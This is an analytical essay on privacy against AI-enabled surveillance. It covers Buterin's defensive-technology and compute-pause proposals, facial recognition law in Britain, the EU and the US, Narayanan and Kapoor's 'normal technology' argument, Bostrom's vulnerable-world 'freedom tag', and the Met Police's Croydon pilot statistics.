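A zero-knowledge proof can replace a document that somebody asks to see, but it does not hide a face in the street, which a camera can record without the person's cooperation.

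### AI on one's own device

People who ask an online AI assistant about an illness or a protest reveal that interest to the company running it. A model on their own device can answer without sending the question anywhere. Vitalik Buterin has tested such models but complains of fragmented interfaces and a power draw of about 35 watts, according to Particle.news' *Vitalik Buterin Steps Up 2026 Self‑Sovereignty Push, Answers Critics Over Privacy‑First Shift*. For tasks that need a cloud model, he suggests removing private details with local software first, paying anonymously, and choosing servers with sealed hardware that the operator should not be able to look inside.

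Local AI can also help disguise an anonymous author. About 33 bits of information are enough to identify one person, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, slightly more than the world's population. Word choice, posting times and favourite topics can provide that information. Buterin once wrote an anonymous post in French and had a local model translate it into English to hide his style. He warns that a single mistake could still reveal the author. A local model also cannot remove records that banks, phone companies and camera operators already hold.

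### Hardware that users can check

Encryption, zero-knowledge proofs and local AI all fail if someone has secretly tampered with the device. In an essay translated by ChainCatcher, Buterin calls for hardware and software that have public designs and that users can ideally verify for themselves. He argues that even the possibility of a backdoor makes people go back to asking whether they trust the manufacturer.

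Public designs do not solve the problem on their own. In bunnie studios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, the engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang recounts designing an open-source laptop from the circuit boards up with his colleague Sean Cross. They found that no modern computer could start without several pieces of closed-source software. A factory could also publish an honest chip design and make a different chip. Buterin cites IRIS, a project that uses infrared light to look inside finished chips, as a starting point. He expects that manufacturers of critical components will eventually have to design their production lines for verification.

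This tool could also be useful for police cameras in the street. British police systems delete faces that don't produce a match, but the public has to trust the police to keep doing so. A camera with verifiable hardware and software could in principle prove that it deletes them. The police would have to choose such cameras or be required by law to use them.

### Who pays for the tools

Nielsen's main practical objection is that markets tend to undersupply public goods such as safety, and that Buterin does not explain how to change the market. He notes that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin accepts that many d/acc projects will need outside money, because companies often profit by controlling a product and d/acc tries to minimise central control.

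One of Buterin's remedies is quadratic funding, in which a central pool tops up small donations. In its pure form, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred donations of $1 give a project $10,000 in total, while one donation of $100 gives it $100. Buterin acknowledges the criticism that this becomes a popularity contest, in which apps that people see get money and the obscure software underneath them may get none. The method also requires a way to distinguish 100 donors from one donor with 100 accounts.

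Some money has reached the field. In 2024 the startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for defensive technology. It paid founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in each company, according to 80,000 Hours. That sum might pay one or two engineers for a year, enough to start an app but far too little to develop a verifiable chip. In October 2025 the Ethereum Foundation (2025), a non-profit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, publicly committed to privacy work. Balvi, a fund created from a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, finances open-source projects, but mostly to combat airborne disease.

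### If there are only a few years left

Buterin was most persuaded by the criticism that good defences may take too long to build, which he had already called fair in his interview. People who work on AI safety argued that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, and that someone therefore also has to slow down the dangerous technology. In January 2025 Buterin conceded that his first essay had offered only vague appeals on this point, and discussed two kinds of regulation.

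One is legal liability. He would hold users liable for harm their AI causes, along with the companies that develop or supply it, because many users could not pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks to cause a catastrophe. Phone companies and hospitals would then have a strong reason to secure their computers, and the same fixes could keep out government spyware. But liability does little to restrain a government that controls its own courts, and Buterin says it does not solve the problem of militaries and other actors above the law.

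If liability proved too weak, he would want a standing ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. A 90% cut would undo a little over three doublings of computing power, and a 99% cut almost seven. Under one design, industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it run only if it receives weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The signatures would work for every device or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured army. The scheme would not apply to consumer laptops.

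Any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's large-scale AI by refusing to sign. Buterin usually distrusts this sort of central power, but it is narrow here because none of the bodies could use it against a single country or company.

Buterin calls both measures "temporary stopgaps", because a task that needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later. But he thinks one year in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency, which seems very optimistic for laws and public adoption. The Covid vaccines are a better example of what an emergency year can achieve. Scientists produced them within a year, but he told 80,000 Hours that others had mostly developed the technology over the previous decade. An emergency year is most productive when much of the work is already done, which is a good reason to start building defences before the emergency.

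In July 2025 Buterin added that AI could speed up defence as well. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and, in one version, kills everyone by 2030. He objected that the scenario's leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. If software developers had highly capable AI too, they could find the flaws in their code before releasing it. He acknowledges that this fails if one actor gets very far ahead, which is close to Amodei's view that defenders need comparably powerful AI. Buterin therefore wants to spread AI widely enough to preserve a balance of power, and thinks a race to beat China would add to the danger.

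By then he also openly supported slowing down. He wrote that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and that a treaty on the most advanced hardware was probably the best way to delay it. In 2024 he had already asked, "if you're buying time, what do you buy time for?" If powerful AI is only a few years away, his case is now mainly for slowing down so that there is time to build the protective tools.

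The argument for building defences is stronger for surveillance, because much of the threat already exists and does not depend on when powerful AI arrives. The computing pause would barely affect facial recognition, which needs very little computing power. It could do more to hinder the analysis of a whole population's conversations, which might need large data centres. But Buterin would trigger the pause when a near-superintelligent AI threatened catastrophe, not when a police force bought more cameras. People can use encrypted messengers and local AI without waiting for a pause or a treaty. Those tools do not protect them from street cameras, where their privacy depends on the operator and the rules it must follow.

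## The case that law must come first

Some computer scientists and many campaigners think that legislation matters more than protective tools and should come before the cameras, because a law can forbid the police to search for a face that its owner cannot encrypt.

### Why a law might work where a tool fails

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, who broke Fawkes and a similar cloaking tool, concluded that legislation was people's "only hope" against facial recognition. They reasoned that a person has to alter a photo before posting it, while a company can copy the photo, keep it, and try every recognition model invented afterwards. If one of them works, the person cannot go back and alter the copy. Even a perfect tool would have come too late for most people, because they already had unaltered photos online before cloaking tools existed, and a model trained on pictures of someone aged 20 can still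 recognise that person at 30.

A law can forbid a use of face recognition, such as searching for protesters, whichever model the police have, and it covers people who use no protective tools. A legislature can also order a company to delete photos that it copied years ago. This argument applies to face recognition, though, and does not show that encryption needs a law to work.

An order to delete data works only if somebody carries it out. The High Court in London ruled in 2012 that the Metropolitan Police's policy of keeping custody photographs of people who were never convicted was unlawful. In June 2026 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, was still unlawfully holding millions of custody images, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*. Companies abroad are even harder to control. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face search engine from pictures it copied from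 the web. The Dutch and Italian data protection authorities fined it heavily, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, but they cannot easily check what is on a server in the United States.

Campaigners disagree about how strict the law should be. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls for a ban in most cases. Twelve groups, including Big Brother Watch and Liberty, have published minimum protections under which the police could use live facial recognition to counter threats to life, catch people suspected of serious crimes, and find missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking. A judge or another independent authority would have to approve each deployment. The police would have to justify their belief that the person they are looking for will be there, and could not use the cameras at protests, schools,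 places of worship or polling stations.

The campaigners agree more on timing. Akiko Hart, the director of Liberty (2026), said safeguards should have been in place before the cameras reached British high streets. StopWatch, which campaigns on police stop and search, says forces have repeatedly introduced biometric surveillance first and looked for a legal justification later. Once a force has bought camera vans and trained officers to use them, a restriction takes away a tool it already has, and the force can defend that tool by pointing to the criminals it has caught.

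Those arrests are also the best argument against waiting for a law. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026) reports that the Croydon cameras helped officers catch suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. If Parliament had required an act first, the police would have had to find these people in other ways and might have missed some. The Home Office also cites a 10.5% fall in crime in the area, but this is weak evidence for the cameras without a comparison with similar places that had none.

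### Early laws and short-lived bans

| Place | What the law restricts | Use before the law | Date of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Companies' collection of fingerprints, face scans and similar data | Mostly fingerprints | October 2008 |
| San Francisco | Facial recognition by city agencies, including the police | Police were not using it at the time | May 2019 |
| Scotland | Police handling of biometric data, including images | No live facial recognition | 2020 |
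| New Orleans | Facial recognition by the police | Police had used it | December 2020 |
| Virginia | Facial recognition by local police | Some forces had used it | 2021 |
| European Union | Live facial recognition by police in public places | Trials | Passed in 2024, applied from February 2025 |
| England and Wales | No specific law yet | Live facial recognition since August 2016 | None |

Illinois is the strongest case for legislating early. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or scans of face geometry. Legislators acted after Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, went bankrupt, raising the question of who would get the fingerprints. Few companies used facial recognition then, but the law also covered faces. When Facebook later began to suggest names for the people in users' photos, those people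 could sue. Facebook paid $650 million to settle, and in 2021 it announced that it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people, though the lawsuit was only one of the pressures on it. In 2022 Clearview settled another case under the law by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States.

The law worked partly because people could enforce it themselves by suing. A successful claim brought $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, which gave lawyers a reason to look for violations. But the legislators exempted state and local government, so the law does not restrain the police. In 2024 they also limited each person to one payment, no matter how many times a company had scanned them.

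City bans can pass much faster. San Francisco's took less than four months from proposal to vote. But bans can also be loosened quickly. New Orleans allowed its police to use facial recognition for violent crimes again in July 2022, about 19 months after banning it. Virginia's near-ban on local police use took effect in July 2021, and a law permitting many uses replaced it a year later. In 2025 The Washington Post reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a privately run camera network for about two years, apparently in breach of even the city's looser rules.

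Even if the law comes first, as campaigners want, someone still needs to check what the police do under it. Scotland had a comprehensive legal framework for police use of images before any live deployment of facial recognition there, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition*. But Scottish police do search stored images, and Computer Weekly found that they collect too little information about these searches for anyone to assess whether they are fair or effective.

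### What the European ban leaves out

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. A presentation published by the Council of the EU listed live biometric identification by the police among the practices the Act would prohibit. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a complete ban, but the deal it reached with national governments that December contained exceptions, as Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU* describes. The limits began to apply on 2 February 2025, nearly four years after the proposal. The first trials had already taken place by then, but the limits reached most European police forces before live facial recognition became routine.

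There are three exceptions. Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism. They may also look for a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

These exceptions apply only if a country passes its own law permitting the use, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start at once, but must request approval within 24 hours. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Except in a terrorist threat, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. A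 British-style watchlist of thousands of faces would be hard to fit into these rules.

However, the ban covers only real-time identification, which leaves a large gap. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) asks in its subtitle whether the result is "much ado about nothing". Adding a short artificial delay does not get the police round the ban, but recording a demonstration and searching the video the next day does. The AI Act classes such searches as high-risk, with separate duties that start later than the ban. A ban on only live facial recognition would not have stopped the Moscow police from tracing the protesters of April 2021.

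Governments also exempted military and national security uses from the AI Act, although the Commission's guidance says to interpret these exclusions narrowly, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban also doesn't cover a shop that looks for thieves on its own behalf. In Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*, the law professor Douwe Korff calls the ban only an "in-principle prohibition".

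Hungary tested the ban the month after it took effect, by allowing facial recognition against people at Pride events. Budapest still held its largest ever Pride that June, and the police later announced that they would not take action against the participants. Walker reports that the Hungarian government gave reasons other than the AI Act, including contradictory statements by the organisers and legal uncertainty caused by the city council's involvement. The size of the crowd may also have mattered. It is therefore hard to credit the Act with protecting the marchers, whom the Hungarian law had already exposed to identification.

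### Britain's ten years without a specific law

The Metropolitan Police first used live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016. In July 2019 a House of Commons committee called for a moratorium, and in August 2020 Liberty won the first legal challenge to the technology, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office launches police facial recognition consultation*. The government rejected a moratorium in 2021 and called the existing legal framework strong, as Biometric Update's *UK government rejects live CCTV face biometrics moratorium* reported.

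By December 2025 the Home Office was calling the rules "complicated and difficult to understand". Members of the public who wanted to know why a camera could scan their face in the high street would have had to read four pieces of legislation, national police guidance and many documents from their local force. But a Home Office spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the department had not changed its mind.

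The government let police keep deploying facial recognition while it consulted the public. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) called the consultation "especially urgent" because ministers were already planning more deployments. In January 2026, before the consultation closed, ministers announced a large investment in live facial recognition. In April the High Court dismissed a challenge by Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, whom police had held for 30 minutes after a false alert. It ruled that the Metropolitan Police's policy on the technology "contains adequate and lawful constraints". The law therefore did constrain police use, but largely through a policy that the police could rewrite.

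On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced the results of the consultation. It promised:

- **A watchdog** to advise on standards, scrutinise police forces and make recommendations to ministers. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology.
- **A specific law** to make police use proportionate and based on intelligence, so that forces use it only "when officers believe wanted people could be present in an area".
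- **A statutory code of practice** for the police, which the government will write in consultation with the watchdog, and a separate code for businesses such as shops.
- **Independent testing** of the technology for bias by age, gender and race.

Parliament has enacted none of this. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), its formal response to the consultation, says only that the government "intends to introduce" a statutory framework. The measures are meant to go into a Police Reform Bill. On 17 November, William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police biometrics in England and Wales, was still waiting for the government to lay the bill before Parliament. The Home Office estimated in December 2025 that new laws would take about two years to pass. Even if that proves right, the act will arrive more than 11 years after the first deployment.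 Meanwhile, £11 million has gone towards tripling the number of camera vans.

If the promised law requires only that wanted people could be present, the police could use the technology in almost any busy street in a city the size of London. The 12 campaign groups want a much stricter test, requiring the police to justify their belief that a particular person will be there. The Home Office's announcement does not mention independent approval for each deployment, which the EU requires. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said she would not expect the police to use the technology over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*, but the announcement does not specify how serious an offence must be.

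One of the Home Office's success stories shows why these details matter. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaking the conditions imposed on them. The other 79 were presumably not wanted for anything. Many people may think such checks are justified, but it is unclear whether they would be legal under a rule about "wanted people".

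In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster welcomed the plans but listed several gaps. He asked which safeguards would be in the act itself and which in the code of practice, who would decide whether a given technology was acceptable, how anyone would enforce the rules on companies, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The division between act and code matters especially because ministers can usually revise a code more easily than Parliament can amend an act.

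The British law may also increase surveillance. The Home Office argued in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (December 2025) that police need a more specific framework to use the technology confidently "at significantly greater scale". The government has separately proposed national purchasing to speed up the adoption of new police technology, and a parliamentary inquiry will examine that proposal, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026). A force that has hesitated for fear of being sued may buy cameras once it knows what is legal. Whether the law left people freer would then depend on how strict its rules were.

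### Amodei's proposals for the United States

Amodei wants American law to get ahead of powerful AI. The simplest policy idea in his June essay is to close the data-broker loophole, which lets government agencies buy Americans' data for bulk analysis. The loophole is older than modern AI, so closing it now would be late. Amodei does not say what agencies should do with the data they have already bought, and a ban on new purchases would leave them free to keep analysing it.

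He would also ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including for the police. He says an automated drone army "sounds like science fiction today", and few officials depend on one yet, so this ban is the clearest example of putting the law first. But he thinks democracies may need such weapons against foreign enemies, so the army would still own weapons that a president could deploy at home. He therefore wants them to be subject to courts, legislation and senior commanders. A legal panel or the courts might hold an off switch, or developers could train the weapons' AI to seek out and obey legitimate authority.

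The word "fully" weakens the proposed ban. If a small crew directed thousands of armed drones and approved their targets, the drones might not count as fully autonomous, yet the government would still have replaced most of the soldiers who could refuse an order. A limit on how many weapons one person may control would address this more directly.

Amodei's proposed right to equally capable AI would help people whom the government takes to court or penalises through a regulator. He suggests adding it to the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, or treating it as part of due process or the constitutional right to a lawyer. To apply it, a court would need to know which AI the government had used, which could be difficult if the system was classified. The right would also do nothing for people whom the government watches or stops but never charges, like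 the passengers police detained in the Moscow metro.

Alongside the essay, Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing AI models and a policy framework on job losses, and promised substantial money to support both. It released no draft law and promised no funding for the civil-liberties ideas.

Amodei also gives a reason to be careful about early laws. From Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy, he thinks a fixed list of requirements could easily lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that matter very little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. A company can correct its own policy fairly quickly, but a legislature may take years to amend a law. Illinois reduced this problem by regulating the collection of biometric data, whatever product a company used it for. The EU's distinction between live and retrospective identification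 is less likely to last, because retrospective searches are becoming faster and can do much of the same harm.

### Governments that will not bind themselves

British and EU laws do not restrain the Russian police. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially during unrest, according to research by the economist Martin Beraja that Walker describes. This seriously limits the case for law, but democracies should still regulate their own police, because a British act can protect people in Britain whatever China does.

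Democracies can also restrict what their companies sell abroad. Federica D'Alessandra, a human rights lawyer at Oxford, suggests the 2014 Arms Trade Treaty as a model, since it restricts sales of weapons that the buyer may use in atrocities. But existing controls have serious gaps. Myanmar's military government bought some of its surveillance technology from American, European and Israeli companies despite export restrictions. A government that cannot buy from the West can also often buy from China, the largest exporter.

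Amodei would rely on incentives. He proposes a coalition of democracies that share AI chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to their adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt civil-liberties safeguards like those he proposes. The offer might persuade a government that wants advanced AI more than it wants to spy on its opponents. In countries outside the coalition, a shortage of chips, much like Buterin's computing pause, would hinder the analysis of a whole population's conversations more than it would hinder facial recognition.

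Beraja points out that a government buying AI surveillance is mostly paying a company to keep processing its data, even when the contract includes cameras. An exporting country could therefore order its companies to cut off an abusive customer after the sale, unless the software runs entirely on the customer's own computers.

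## The case against treating this as an emergency

Two independent arguments suggest that the defences are less urgent. One is that institutions take decades to absorb a new technology, however fast it improves, so societies will have time to respond. The other is that surveillance protects people from crime, and perhaps from catastrophe, so rushing to block it could do harm.

### Why inventions take decades to matter

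Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the argument about speed in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies gradually. They distinguish four things that people often confuse. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or organisation's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work.

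Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether they will commit another crime, and found that most relied on statistical methods several decades old. They also describe a tool from the company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help a doctor who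 hasn't yet noticed the disease.

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, summarise the point as "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. Use has grown a great deal since then, but the argument doesn't depend on AI being weak or unpopular. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because the obstacles lie outside the AI.

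Narayanan and Kapoor still list mass surveillance among the risks that become "far more important" than catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. They exclude military AI from their analysis, so they offer no forecast for armed drones. Their argument also does not extend to laws against harms AI is already causing, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship.

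### A government that can order adoption

A government can order the adoption of AI surveillance, but people still have to be trained and watchlists built. In England and Wales, where each police force decides for itself, fewer than a third of forces were using live facial recognition ten years after the first trial. In Russia, one system spread from five regions to 60 in about two years, according to its supplier. Central direction may therefore shorten adoption from a decade to a few years, but the Russian authorities still needed officers, courts and cells to punish the people the cameras identified.

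A harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that the pressures that slow adoption elsewhere can be weak in surveillance. Organisations adopt risky technology slowly when its mistakes hurt them or when a regulator holds them responsible. A hospital that misses sepsis cases faces patient deaths and lawsuits. When a facial recognition system picks out the wrong person, most of the harm falls on that person, and a police force that answers to nobody has little reason to wait for a better system.

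Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with social media, and they expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. People can usually trace a self-driving car crash to the vehicle, and the self-driving company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. The harms of social media are much harder to attribute, and regulators have been slow to act. Surveillance is closer to social media, because nobody can count the people who stayed away from a protest out of fear.

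*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) argues that slow diffusion explains why AI will not quickly replace office workers, but that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The argument concerns people who use AI for hacking or biological attacks. A small intelligence unit with access to a country's phone records is in much the same position, since it could start using a new model without reorganising a ministry. A national police force that wants to patrol with facial recognition would more likely have to go through the slow process.

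### Cameras that need only new software

Much of the slow work of surveillance is already done. Governments and companies spent decades installing cameras, selling phones and building databases, and new software can use all of them. The work of watching footage and listening to calls held surveillance back, and AI can do both. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in their guide that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that were not holding it back. That is a good reason to doubt many predictions about office work, but it applies poorly to surveillance.

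The next obstacle is acting on what the software finds. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police ran live facial recognition from fixed cameras at the two ends of Croydon's high street, in south London. The force says it made 173 arrests, one for every 35 minutes of use. That works out at about 101 hours of scanning in six months, or 2.3% of the time. The cameras run only when officers are there to respond to alerts, and better software would not increase the number of officers.

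But that limit exists because the police want to make arrests. If a government only wanted to know who had walked down the high street, it could leave the same cameras on for all 4,368 hours without sending any officers. Even if installing a network takes years, a single decision may be enough to change its purpose. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes the general objection that gradual effects need not stay gradual.

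The extra time from slow diffusion helps the public only if somebody uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor call the slow pace of regulation a problem even if AI spreads no faster than it does now. In Croydon, three years passed between the first street trials and the government's promise of a law, a delay Inside Croydon complained about in *Croydon MP promises new laws for Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

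### Which measures would be extraordinary

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose extraordinary government action. They think a measure is more extraordinary if it responds to predicted rather than past harm, if it restricts people other than those who would do the harm, and if it bypasses the normal process of making law. They prefer "resilience", which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

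By these tests, an act of Parliament on police facial recognition would be quite ordinary. The police already use the technology, the act would restrict the police themselves, and Parliament would debate it first. Amodei's proposal to stop agencies buying Americans' data would also pass these tests. Buterin's plan for cutting the world's computing power by at least 90% would fail them, because it would stop thousands of harmless projects to prevent a disaster that had not yet happened. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore want lawmakers to act soon on nearly everything that campaigners ask of them.

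Their historical examples offer a better reason to avoid emergency measures. Governments that panic about a technology often give themselves more power to watch people. In the 1990s the US government feared that encryption would help criminals, so it restricted exports of encryption software, proposed backdoors and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption went on to protect online banking and private messages. If the emergency policy had lasted, it would have weakened one of the few defences that work against a powerful state. They also trace part of the growth of FBI surveillance to the bombings that followed the invention of dynamite.

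### Bostrom's urn

The other argument starts from the dangers that surveillance might prevent. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

Nick Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard finds a way to set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Szilard could keep the easier method secret, but other physicists would soon discover it. No government could confiscate all the glass, metal and batteries.

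From there the argument for surveillance goes as follows:

1. If technology keeps developing, someone may eventually find an easy way for one person to cause mass destruction.
2. States cannot reliably stop every individual from doing something that almost everybody condemns.
3. A few people would use such a weapon even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.
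4. Secrecy, bans on materials, the threat of punishment and efforts to change people's motives would not be enough.
5. Police would therefore have to watch everyone closely enough to interrupt the preparations.
6. Such a system would take many years to build, while the warning might come only days or hours ahead, so it would have to exist beforehand.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation only if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether there is a technology that would by default devastate the civilization that invents it, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there isn't.

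The fourth step is less obvious than the others. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would remove only 5 to 10% of the risk, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation. It might be one, a hundred or ten thousand. Halving a number lowers it by only about 0.3 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3). If the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, each equally likely, halving the group lowers the chance of disaster by between 0.3/6 and 0.3/3, which is 5 to 10 percentage points.

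### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates sufficient surveillance with a "freedom tag", worn around the neck and fitted with multidirectional cameras and microphones. AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the video. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. The system would cost $140 per person per year, or about $1.1 trillion in total, which Bostrom puts at less than 1% of world output.

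The tag would also defeat most of the tools Buterin wants to build. The authorities wouldn't need to break encryption, because the cameras would show them whatever people typed and read.

Bostrom does not recommend building such a surveillance system. He deliberately sets aside most of the arguments against surveillance and gives no overall verdict. He acknowledges that even a system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", available to anyone able to switch it on. As possible safeguards, he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve the system's operation and showing each official only the information needed for a particular decision. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a much worse one begun in a crisis, because after a few cities had been destroyed the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real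 plotter.

This argument, by contrast, favours urgency. If such a system were ever needed, it would have to exist before the weapon did. Campaigners reason similarly about laws and cameras, because the protection takes years to build and the danger may come sooner.

Bostrom's argument gives very little support to the surveillance that governments are buying. It covers only acts that more than 99% of people would condemn, and it requires police to stop them almost without fail. Street cameras can't detect someone preparing a virus in a kitchen. A country could take the practical first steps he suggests without recording faces in the street. These are background checks in some laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials, and limiting DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored suppliers. The same is true of screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Narayanan and Kapoor also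 favour, although they start from a much less alarming view of technology.

### When the centre is the source of the risk

Buterin's general objection to the freedom tag is that the people in charge of it may be the danger. In his 2025 essay, he draws his examples from Covid, writing that research funded by several major governments may have started the pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and that compulsory measures caused a lasting political backlash. The origin of Covid is still disputed, so the airborne example is the strongest. That failure could happen without malice because many countries followed a central body that was wrong.

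A freedom tag would be much more dangerous to get wrong, because it would also let the people in charge find anyone who objected. Bostrom's safeguards include close monitoring of the officers, but someone has to control that monitoring too.

Buterin's alternative is to make attacks less harmful. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which filtered indoor air and cheap virus testers have already slowed the spread. The pandemic then ends even if only 60% of people wear masks when a tester beeps and stay at home when infected. This works against many diseases but would not help against Bostrom's nuclear weapon made from glass and metal. Buterin warns that in a world where attack is easier than defence, someone may pose as the protector and then stay in power permanently. He and Bostrom disagree largely about how often a good defence exists. There are promising defences against pandemics, and funding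 them does not create a tool that a later government could turn on its opponents.

### The police case and the Croydon pilot

Police chiefs claim less than Bostrom does. They say facial recognition catches people who have already harmed others. Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, said policing would fail if it could not "keep pace with criminals through technology", Digital Journal reported. Croydon is now the force's main example. The force wrote that "the results speak for themselves" in *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, a press release about expanding facial recognition into the West End.

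The police arrested about one in 2,700 of the more than 470,000 people who passed the cameras during 24 operations. One woman had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years. Another 37 arrests were for breaking court-imposed conditions, and 61% of the offences behind the arrests had taken place in Croydon. The force calls everyone it arrested a "wanted criminal", although some were suspects who had not yet been convicted.

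The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find people. Officers had failed for months or years to catch some of them by other means. It is unknown how many of those arrested would have been caught without the cameras, but it seems fairly clear that the woman who had been at large for 20 years would not have been.

The claim about crime is much weaker. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, and that offences against women and girls fell by 21%. Using the same months rules out the change of seasons as an explanation, but several others remain:

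- Crime may have fallen in similar places without cameras. If it fell by 8% there, the pilot could explain only about 2.5 points of Croydon's fall.
- The force chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot. Places picked after an unusually bad period tend to improve whatever the police do.
- Every operation brought specialist officers and neighbourhood teams onto the street. Their presence may have deterred crime even if the cameras did nothing.
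- Some offenders may have moved a few streets away.

Chance could also matter, depending on how many crimes there were. If the area had 300 in the earlier period, a 10.5% fall would be about 32 fewer, and random variation would produce a change that large about one time in five. If it had 3,000, chance would be very unlikely to explain the fall. The force published the percentages without the counts or a comparison area. Its interim figure was a 12% fall after three months, according to HSToday's *12% Crime Reduction Following New Live Facial Recognition Pilot in UK*. If the two halves of the pilot had similar amounts of crime, the fall in the second three months must have been about 9% for the total to end at 10.5%.

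In a better test, the police would choose at random which of a group of similar high streets get cameras. Some of the other streets would get the same number of officers without cameras, to separate the effect of the cameras from that of the officers. The police would also count crimes in the surrounding streets. This would not be very hard to arrange, since the force already decides where and when to run each operation.

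### Wrongful stops and bias

After Croydon's one false alert, officers spoke briefly with the person and let them go. The Metropolitan Police adds that no false alert from live facial recognition has ever led to an arrest. But Big Brother Watch cites a man wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition match, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Both statements could be true, because the force's claim covers only live alerts, and police also arrest people after searching stored images.

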